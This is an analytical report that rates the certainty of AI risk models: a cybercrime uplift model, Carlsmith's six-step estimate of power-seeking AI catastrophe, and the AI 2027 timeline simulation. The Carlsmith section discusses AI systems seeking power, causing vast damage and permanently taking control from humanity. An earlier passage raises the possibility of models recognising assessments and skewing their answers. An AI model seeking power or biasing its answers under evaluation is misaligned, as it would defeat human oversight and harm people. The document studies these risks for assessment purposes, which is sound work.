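*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest to what GRADE does. It reports on a workshop of 22 experts, and three of its authors also helped build the cyber model. It proposes recording the evidence and level of confidence behind every assumption in a risk model, so that the model's maintainers know which assumptions to revisit when conditions change. It also lists reviewing other fields' standards for model quality as a research priority.

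### The case for publishing the numbers

AI companies mostly decide when to add safeguards by testing what a system can do. Their definitions leave a lot of room for interpretation. Microsoft's framework, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with low to medium skill. Murray and colleagues argue that tests of ability do not measure risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours because engineers estimate how often failures happen.

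Exact numbers also make disagreement more useful. Two experts who both expect AI to help criminals "significantly" may not notice that one means 10% and the other tenfold. For example, the nine experts disagreed about what limits the number of gangs, which gave researchers a question they could investigate.

Murray and colleagues add that a numerical forecast can be proved wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and reported losses do not change, its makers have to review it. This check would work for a very large effect across a whole category of crime, but the small-firm scenario would be hard to refute. The most likely values in the table imply that late-2025 AI adds roughly $40 million a year in ransoms. Worldwide ransom payments fell by about $450 million from 2023 to 2024, according to figures the developers cite, so an increase of that size would be hard to detect among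 ordinary changes.

### Doubts from the workshop

Validation was a recurring problem. Many AI risk models describe disasters that have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of modelling. Cybercrime models are easier to validate because attacks are frequent, but sources disagree widely about the damage. Jackson and colleagues also expect a baseline free of AI use to become harder to obtain, since criminals will use AI in ways that incident reports do not record. Cybercrime modellers may soon have no equivalent of the control group that cancer modellers could draw from a country without screening.

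Participants also doubted that more detail makes a model better. Most current models treat their factors as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. A model with 5 factors has 10 pairs that might be related, while the small-firm scenario, with 14 factors, has 91. Asking experts about all of them would be impractical, and the answers might add more uncertainty than they removed.

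Using language models as experts raises a problem that human experts do not, because the estimator belongs to the same class of technology as the AI whose danger it is estimating. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may recognise when they are taking part in an assessment and give biased answers. In the cyber model, the language model gave lower estimates of harm than people did. Nothing suggests this was deliberate, but underestimating harm is the error that would worry a regulator most. Murray and colleagues themselves say that the language-model estimates of total risk may be systematically too low.

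Some participants thought that current models give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only a few scenarios. A lower bound could show that risk has crossed a threshold, but not that risk is still below it. The cyber model does not give a lower bound, because its errors run in both directions. It leaves out most scenarios and handles rare, very costly attacks poorly, which lowers the total. It also assumes that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not adapt, which raises the total.

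The workshop's main proposal was to build several models with different assumptions and compare them. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may produce different figures for the damage and still rank the same safeguard first. That agreement would mean little, however, if both models used estimates from the same language model.

### Which uses the rating could support

The developers hope that regulators and companies will eventually use such models to set risk thresholds and check whether a system stays below them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for providers of the most advanced models to model systemic risks with state-of-the-art methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code does not define those methods, and experts have not agreed on them. A company could reasonably use a model like this one to meet this request, but it could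 not use a result rated as very low certainty as evidence that the risk is acceptable.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at present, but suggest that the results may help with relative questions, such as which risks to address first. Even this use is uncertain, because eight of the nine scenarios have only language-model estimates, and the results for two of the nine are partly a side effect of narrower ranges. Human experts estimated only one scenario, so nobody has checked whether they would put the scenarios in the same order.

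The rating does support using the model to choose what to study next, as the wound model did for a trial. Experts disagreed most about how many attackers there would be, how often they would attack and how much damage they would do, so better evidence on these would reduce the disagreement most. For success rates, Jackson and colleagues suggest running controlled studies in which only some novices get help from AI, then comparing the results with the model's prediction for the same step. AI developers and evaluators already run studies of this kind. These studies would replace a judgment about the effect of AI with a measurement, but only for the AI systems and people studied. Murray and colleagues consider such studies impractical for attacks by states, so estimates for those scenarios would still depend on judgment.

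## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that humans would permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. Murray and colleagues could start from crimes that victims had reported, but Carlsmith had no past cases to start from because the event has never happened. He divided it into six steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

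Joseph Carlsmith was then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk. He mainly wanted to set out the argument clearly enough for people to disagree with it productively, and he did not discuss which measures might reduce the risk. Funders use such estimates more practically, to help decide how much to spend on prevention. Bates notes in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the charitable Future Fund, that the fund gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its direction.

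### The six steps

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. The systems also make and carry out plans, using a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power would make possible. Carlsmith gives this 65%, based on forecasts that he does not defend in the report.
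2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%). His main doubt is that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the same work.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%). Developers have little direct control over the objectives that training produces. On the other hand, selecting strongly against visible power-seeking might go a long way, and ordinary testing should expose many problems.
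4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina (65%). Carlsmith expects smaller failures to give warning first, but doubts that every developer will heed them.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95%).

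Multiplying the six probabilities in order gives running products of 65%, 52%, 20.8%, 13.5%, 5.4% and 5.1%, so the arithmetic is right. Bates describes the structure as a decision tree in which failure at any step leads to no catastrophe.

As in the COVID-19 isolation model, the result depends on every factor, and modest changes to all six can change it a lot. If every probability were a quarter lower, the result would fall from 5.1% to 0.9%. If the chance of each step failing were a quarter lower, so that 40% became 55%, for example, the result would rise to 13.5%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

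Bates could not find any published account of which steps changed when Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Raising both 40% steps to 56% would be enough to bring the estimate above 10%.

AI has advanced so far since 2021 that the first step now looks close to certain. Setting it to 100% and leaving the other steps unchanged gives an overall estimate of 7.9%. The other steps may need to change too, because Carlsmith was counting on 50 years being a long time to make progress on controlling AI systems' objectives, and there will be less time if advanced AI arrives earlier.

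### What other judges made of the same steps

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviewers, including philosophers and AI researchers, and Carlsmith collected their responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Twelve reviewers published an overall estimate. Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for a review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Carlsmith reports their median answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

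| Step | Carlsmith | Invited reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are feasible | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Under 1% to 95% | 5% |
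| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

The reviewers' ranges leave out one last-step answer that may reflect a misreading. They also leave out most answers from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher unconnected with the wound study, who merged several steps.

The highest overall estimate is nearly four million times the lowest, and the median is about 3%. Similar totals can also come from opposite views. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace thought such systems unlikely by 2070 (10%) but very likely to do great damage if they came (95%). The engineer thought them very likely (90%) but unlikely to do that much damage (10%). Treating the first step as certain now would raise Wallace's estimate to about 17% but the engineer's to only 2.5%.

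The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the early steps, and their combined probability for the first three is 42%, twice his 21%. After five steps it is 0.5%, about a tenth of his 5.4%. They therefore disagree mostly about whether people would contain dangerous systems after deployment. The invited reviewers also disagreed about this. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected correction to be fairly easy, partly because other AI systems would help, and gave the fifth step 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that governments and companies would respond adequately and gave it 95%.

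Carlsmith lowered his confidence slightly because of the superforecasters' answers. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how well their record on shorter-term questions indicated their accuracy on this one. He also considered the last step largely a question of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters.

### Rating the 5%

The rating below is this report's own application of the 2021 guidance, since neither Carlsmith nor the GRADE working group appears to have published one. The first claim to rate is that the risk is 5%. A one-off event has no observable frequency, but its "true" risk can be defined as the probability that an unbiased judge with all the existing evidence would give.

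All six inputs are judgments. GRADE accepts what experts have observed as evidence, but not their conclusions. The nurses in the wound study had watched ulcers heal, but experts have observed almost nothing relevant to these inputs. The fifth input is the probability that humanity loses control after AI systems cause a trillion dollars of damage. Nobody has observed such a case, so its certainty is very low, and the certainty of the third and fourth inputs is little better. Since the product is sensitive to every factor, the lowest-input rule limits the output to very low certainty.

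The estimate is also indirect for a funder, who needs to know how much a grant would reduce the risk, because the model has no step for that. The last step raises a separate problem because it depends on values. A government that regards the permanent loss of human power as unacceptable in itself can stop after step five. Stopping there barely changes Carlsmith's figure, but it more than doubles the product of the superforecasters' estimates, from 0.2% to 0.5%.

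### Are these the right steps?

Carlsmith accepts that his six steps do not cover every route to catastrophe. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system less capable than the one he defines might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he calls estimates based on his steps lower bounds, which is correct only if the six probabilities are not too high. He also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

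The best-known objection to Carlsmith's estimate is that breaking an event into many steps makes it look unlikely. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who divided the argument for AI catastrophe into five stages, points out that even a 90% chance at each stage gives only 59% overall. If people are reluctant to say 99% when they mean it, each added step pushes the total further below what they believe.

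People may also fail to update on the earlier steps. Suppose that governments and companies are equally likely to turn out careless or careful, and that each of three steps has an 80% chance of happening if they are careless and 20% if they are careful. Someone who judges each step separately will give each 50% and get 12.5% for all three. The true chance is 26%, because each step that happens is a sign of carelessness. The second step has a 68% chance if the first happens, and the third has a 76% chance if the first two happen.

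Several comparisons suggest that multiplying the steps does give a lower figure than estimating the overall probability directly. The superforecasters' median estimates for the steps multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, got 0.4% by multiplying and said he would have expected a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, and he gave 65% overall. Bates surveyed 42 people about similar steps, and their average answers multiply to 18.7%, compared with 23.2% when he asked for the probability directly.

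All four gaps are in the same direction, but they do not show which figure is wrong, because a direct guess may be too high. Part of the superforecasters' gap could come from using medians. If one person rates two steps at 10% and 100%, another at 100% and 10%, and a third at 10% and 10%, the median for each step is 10%. Those medians multiply to 1%, although two of the three people think the overall chance is 10%.

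Carlsmith raised the multiple-stage problem himself. He replied that an argument with few steps can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method does not make another method better. Some events do require many conditions. He also redid the estimate with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. He conceded that this does little to rule out bias, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

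Multiplying probabilities can also produce a high estimate of risk. Nate Soares thinks survival requires many things to go right. If it needed six things, each with an 80% chance, the risk of catastrophe would be 74%. Participants in a discussion described in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* thought Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism, but they did not recommend simply switching to the pessimistic one. There is no neutral way to divide the problem into steps, so the choice of structure adds uncertainty that none of the published ranges includes.

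Bates argues that people tend to overestimate the risk. When the inputs are very uncertain, a single low value makes the product low. Suppose the true probability of each of two steps is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. In three of the four combinations, the product is 9% or less. Using the survey answers, Bates puts the best estimate at 1.6% once such AI exists and thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. However, a funder weighing expected harm needs the average, which is 25% in this example. Bates's argument is more useful for choosing what to study, such as whether the third step is likely or unlikely.

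Agreement between these estimates would be weak evidence. Bates searched two online forums for quantitative models of AI catastrophe and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that put new numbers into the same structure. Brozek and colleagues warn against this kind of double counting. Nobody can compare the model's output with events until 2070 either, unless the catastrophe happens sooner. Anyone can inspect and criticise the model's structure, which is a merit but does not validate the model.

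Carlsmith adds two doubts of his own. Detailed pictures of the future tend to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed, and most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who were already worried about it.

### The forecasters' record

Because the inputs are judgments, the track record of the people who make them matters. The best evidence so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports how the participants did.

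Participants badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Participants overestimated progress on climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

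Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the current trend.

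Superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to the steps about building the AI systems, and lower ones to the steps about damage and control. These answers do not fit the explanation that superforecasters are too relaxed about AI catastrophe because they underestimated AI progress. The four AI questions on which they underestimated progress tested only how fast the technology would improve. Those questions are also closely related, so the four misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be.

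Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers, would not settle the matter either. The tournament has so far found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, so weighting by accuracy would not clearly raise or lower the estimate. With only 38 questions, a real relationship could have been missed by chance, but more questions will resolve in 2030.

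### Is the risk above 0.1%?

The claim that the risk is above 0.1% leaves much more room for error than the claim that it is 5%. Carlsmith's six probabilities would all have to fall by almost half to bring their product down to 0.1%. Ten of the twelve invited reviewers gave estimates above 0.1%, and the superforecasters' overall estimate is ten times that threshold.

A low enough probability for a single step would still undermine the claim. If either the third or the fifth step had a probability below about 0.8%, the product would fall below 0.1% with Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.1% and 0.5% for these two steps. The product of the superforecasters' medians is only twice the 0.1% threshold, so halving any one median would bring the product down to the threshold.

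Low certainty is defensible for this claim, because Carlsmith's figure for either of those steps could be about fifty times too high without changing the conclusion. A rater who applied the lowest-input rule strictly might still choose very low because of Thorstad's published values. Moderate would be too high, because the judges all used the same structure, many of them came from circles already interested in AI risk, and there are no observations relevant to the fifth step. In GRADE's wording, a low rating means that the risk *may* be above 0.1%.

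It would be much harder to say whether the risk is above or below the Future Fund's 3%. Six of the twelve reviewers are above that figure and six are below it. Although the fund's question assumed that such AI exists and Carlsmith's does not, it is hard to see how any claim either way could be rated higher than very low certainty.

### Why very low certainty is not reassuring

One comment on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". GRADE rates the certainty of an estimate separately from the probability being estimated. The 5% is an estimate of how likely the disaster is, and a very low certainty rating means that the true risk could be much higher or lower.

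A claim that the risk is below 1% would also be rated very low certainty. The evidence for it is no better than the evidence for Carlsmith's estimate, and eight of the twelve reviewers put the risk higher. A very low certainty rating for his estimate is therefore not a reason to assume that the risk is negligible.

Uncertainty can strengthen the case for acting. If the true risk were equally likely to be 0.5% or 20%, the average would be about 10%, twice Carlsmith's original figure. Similarly, Bates, whose own estimate is lower, would have to think very hard before donating bone marrow to save a stranger if donating carried a 1.6% chance of death.

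## The AI 2027 timeline simulation and the dispute over its structure

Carlsmith used other people's forecasts to give the arrival of advanced AI a single probability. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a simulation of the arrival date. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The simulation accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes month by month how a fictional company automates its programming by March 2027 and soon afterwards has AI far beyond human ability.

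*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the simulation, which estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". The company could then use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The estimated date could affect whether a student starts a long degree or how quickly a government writes safety laws. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks.

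### From task lengths to a date

The simulation starts from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and checks which tasks an AI can complete. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, this was 15 minutes. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three and a half months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9.

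They then judged what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose six weeks of work. Lifland chose ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, partly because real projects lack the clear feedback of test tasks. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, they would take about 73 months, and the superhuman coder would arrive in 2031.

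Two further assumptions bring the date forward. The first is that growth may speed up by itself. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. If each takes 10% less, the same 16 doublings take only 37 months.

The other assumption is that AI speeds up AI research. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would make progress on algorithms 8.5 times as fast. In the simulation, half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, so overall progress would be about 4.75 times as fast. The speed-up starts small in 2025 and grows gradually. The developers also added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better systems internally than they release.

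Each run draws values for most of these quantities from their ranges, then counts forward day by day until the superhuman coder arrives. Thousands of runs give a spread of dates. The original version kept two numbers fixed in every run, the 15-minute starting point and the 10% change in doubling time.

Lifland put more trust in a second version, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for each remaining difficulty, such as working without automatic feedback (six months in Lifland's estimate). The table shows the original medians with 80% ranges.

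| Forecast for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon version | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps version | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |

Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave later dates, with a median of 2032 from the second version and 2033 overall.

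### A curve that reaches infinity

A computational physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal (2025) published the best-known criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, in June 2025. It centres on the growth curve. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times form a geometric series, and even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon on this curve becomes infinite before the end of 2028, whatever its length in 2025 and however long a horizon the superhuman coder needs.

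The table shows how much this matters. It gives the months needed with median doubling times, before any allowance for AI speeding up research.

| Starting time horizon and horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 minutes to 1 month | 42 | 28 |
| 15 minutes to 1,200 years | 104 | 41 |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 234 | 45 |

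An AI that could only manage tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would be useless, yet the faster curve places it just eight months behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A Reddit user ran the full simulation from that starting point. The most likely arrival date was still around mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the runs with constant or slowing growth took much longer. The faster curve therefore determined the most likely date almost regardless of the starting point, but not the whole forecast.

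Little evidence supported this curve. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. They matched the data about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

titotal also ran the simulation backwards. It gave a research speed multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which makes no sense if 1 means no help from AI. The cause turned out to be an error in the code. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the developers had meant algorithmic progress to be 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the program used 3.06. Correcting this alone moved the median about nine months later.

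The write-up of the second version showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the program never used it. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates. Lifland and Jurkovic had published those ranges, but readers could easily assume they came from the curve.

### The developers' reply

Lifland replied under titotal's article the same day. He acknowledged several errors and awarded titotal $500, but he did not think the criticisms overturned the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. He called the simulation the "least bad" model available and challenged others to build a better one. He argued that publishing a flawed model at least lets others see the reasoning and correct it.

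The main disagreement was about whether growth in AI's time horizon should speed up at all. The developers argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so its time horizon will become infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. They also think that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because planning skills carry over. titotal doubts this, since AI systems learn from examples and there are many more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Even if the developers are right about the long run, their argument does not show that the acceleration had begun by 2025, or that it amounts to 10% per doubling.

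In their write-up, Lifland and Jurkovic respond to the nanosecond test by noting that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the chance that growth is already accelerating. That is reasonable, but it means users cannot safely change one input at a time, as most people do when they test a model.

By then Lifland had already revised the simulation, mostly at the suggestion of another reader, Peter Johnson. The revision moved the median of the time-horizon version from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, which accounted for research becoming harder as the easy discoveries run out, moved the median by 13 months. The original equations assumed that research would not become harder, and the developers later wrote that they had not realised this. Letting the 10% vary, as titotal had wanted, moved the median by only one month.

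### Rating the original forecast

There appears to be no published GRADE rating of the simulation, so the rating below is again an original application of the 2021 guidance. The output is the April 2025 time-horizon forecast with Lifland's inputs, and the target is the claim that a superhuman coder is more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027.

| Input | Source | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
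| Time horizon in early 2025 | METR's tests | Moderate |
| Doubling time | Trend across 11 AI systems | Low |
| Time horizon a superhuman coder needs | Judgement | Very low |
| Speed-up of research by AI | Judgement | Very low |

Under the lowest-input rule, the output has very low certainty if it is sensitive to either of the last two inputs. A rater might check this by changing the required time horizon from one month to 1,200 years. This moves the date by about five years if the doubling time is constant, but by only about one year on the faster curve. A rater who tested only the faster curve could decide that the input hardly matters and leave it out of the rule. That rater would be excluding the weakest input because of an untested assumption about the shape of growth.

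A model can have wrong input values or structural errors, meaning wrong equations. Sensitivity analysis on the inputs can reveal input errors but may hide structural ones. Drawing thousands of values for every input doesn't help, because every run uses the same equations. The developers allowed for three growth shapes, more than many modellers do, but all the accelerating runs used one formula, and no run allowed for research becoming harder.

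To find an error of structure, a modeller has to replace the equations and see whether the conclusion survives. titotal drew six curves that someone could defend from METR's data by arguing that certain points should count more than others, without endorsing any of them. With Lifland's required time horizon, they put the superhuman coder at the following dates:

| Assumed growth | Superhuman coder |
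|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster | Mid-2026 |
| The simulation's faster curve, with Jurkovic's other inputs | End of 2026 |
| Constant, at the pace since 2024 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2031 |
| Constant, at the pace since 2019 | 2035 |
| Levelling off | Never |

The claim that arrival by the end of 2027 is more likely than not is false on four of the six curves. It is also inconsistent with the developers' own revised estimate, a chance of roughly 25% to 40%. The claim should therefore be rated very low certainty, even by someone who finds the judgements about inputs persuasive.

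Lifland said that even without any built-in acceleration, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would still be above 10% if one accepted the rest of the model. This weaker claim holds under at least one change to the model's structure, so someone who would prepare for a one in ten chance of early arrival could give it a higher rating, of low certainty.

### From 2027 to 2032 and back

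The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the simulation in December 2025. It combines the date of full coding automation with the speed of progress afterwards. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder. A company that had one would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is somewhat less demanding than the superhuman coder.

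| Date | Milestone | Median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 | – |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | February 2029 | Structure |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland 2032 | Mostly structure |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | New data and judgement |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Two new methods of estimation |
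| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | METR's estimate and judgement |

The new model's central run reached a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old simulation's central run on the faster curve. About two of those years came from a smaller speed-up of research before full automation. Another year came from the need for computing power to run experiments, which the old simulation had ignored. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added a fourth year, and changes to other inputs added the fifth. The developers reported that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had. Lifland's own inputs gave late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he used his judgement to add about a year and a half for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data.

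The forecast still depended heavily on the growth curve. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a constant doubling time would have delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. It used results from newer AI systems and shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that cut alone moves his date about six months earlier.

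In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate the date that do not depend on time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and five months for each doubling of the uplift above 1. The uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in mid-2028.

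The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. An internal Anthropic survey gave an average of 4, while a METR study found values as low as 1.04, which METR thought were too low because of who took part. An uplift of 4 would shorten the wait to about 13 months, and 1.04 would lengthen it to about 44.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This agreement is weak support, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the methods use the same equations for how AI speeds up research. The developers acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of a simple uplift calculation before choosing his uplift inputs.

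### The November 2026 update

The largest recent change came from outside the model. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about test difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

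Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from these figures that AI was already making progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, all of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning that a company with one would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

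The 1.7 follows from METR's estimates of a total acceleration of 1.9 and an 80% share for AI, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives 1.72. If AI accounted for only 40%, the figure would be 1.36. If the total acceleration were 1.1 and AI's share stayed at 80%, it would be 1.08. A rater would therefore need to assess the 80% separately, and it is a guess. METR's public report also omits the detailed evidence for its conclusion that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

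*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions, including those of sceptics and of several people who now expect powerful AI sooner. Many of them changed their minds because of the same METR report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond that report.

### What events have tested so far

The simulation's assumed doubling time has matched later estimates closely. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed 4.5 months, and a year later, with several new AI systems to measure, Lifland again estimated 4.5 months and Kokotajlo estimated 4. The new measurements are much less informative about the shape of the curve, because a few more doublings cannot distinguish a steady fast pace from an accelerating one. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suggested that the faster pace might come from a temporary boost as companies expanded one kind of training.

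The original time-horizon version gave 2026 the highest probability of any single year. In August 2026 its developers still forecast the less demanding Automated Coder for 2027 or later. This is only weak evidence against the early peak that the curve produced, because the simulation spread its probability over many years.

The research speed-up is the hardest part to score. In August the developers thought it was well behind the scenario's pace, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In November they thought it was five months ahead. Because their assessment reversed in three months, the speed-up is not yet a firm test.

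A real external validation would compare the forecast date with the arrival of a superhuman coder, but the forecast would no longer be needed by then. The nearest substitute is to compare each version's intermediate predictions with later measurements. Running the simulation backwards in 2025 was a crude form of this check, and it exposed a coding error that sampling more input values could not have revealed.

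### One path among many

The AI 2027 story is distinct from the timeline simulation, though readers often treat the two as one forecast. The story follows a single path to two alternative endings, and Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as one of many possible futures. They first set the arrival of advanced AI in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median date. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028, but they kept 2027 in the story because he still considered it the most likely single year and rewriting would take too much time. In November 2025 they added a note to the website to prevent misunderstanding.

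The team developed the story in parallel with the simulation, not from its output, and used the simulation mostly to check that the dates were plausible. A widely shared chart of rising time horizons added to the confusion. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the simulation used 10%, and Lifland confirmed that the curve did not come from the simulation.

GRADE rates the certainty of an estimate or a claim about one, so it can't rate the AI 2027 scenario as a whole, which has hundreds of events and a close to zero chance of happening exactly as written. The scenario's individual predictions can be scored. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario when averaged over categories, and 75% when averaged over individual predictions. By August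 2026 the developers put the pace at 70% to 90%, after dropping some of the older predictions from the calculation.

The story's other predictions had mixed results. Its prediction that coding automation would become a major theme in early 2026 was correct, and the gap between the best Chinese and American systems was about seven months, close to the six it described. But in the story the Chinese government merges the country's leading AI projects by mid-2026, and this had not happened. That error does not affect the simulation, which contains nothing about China.
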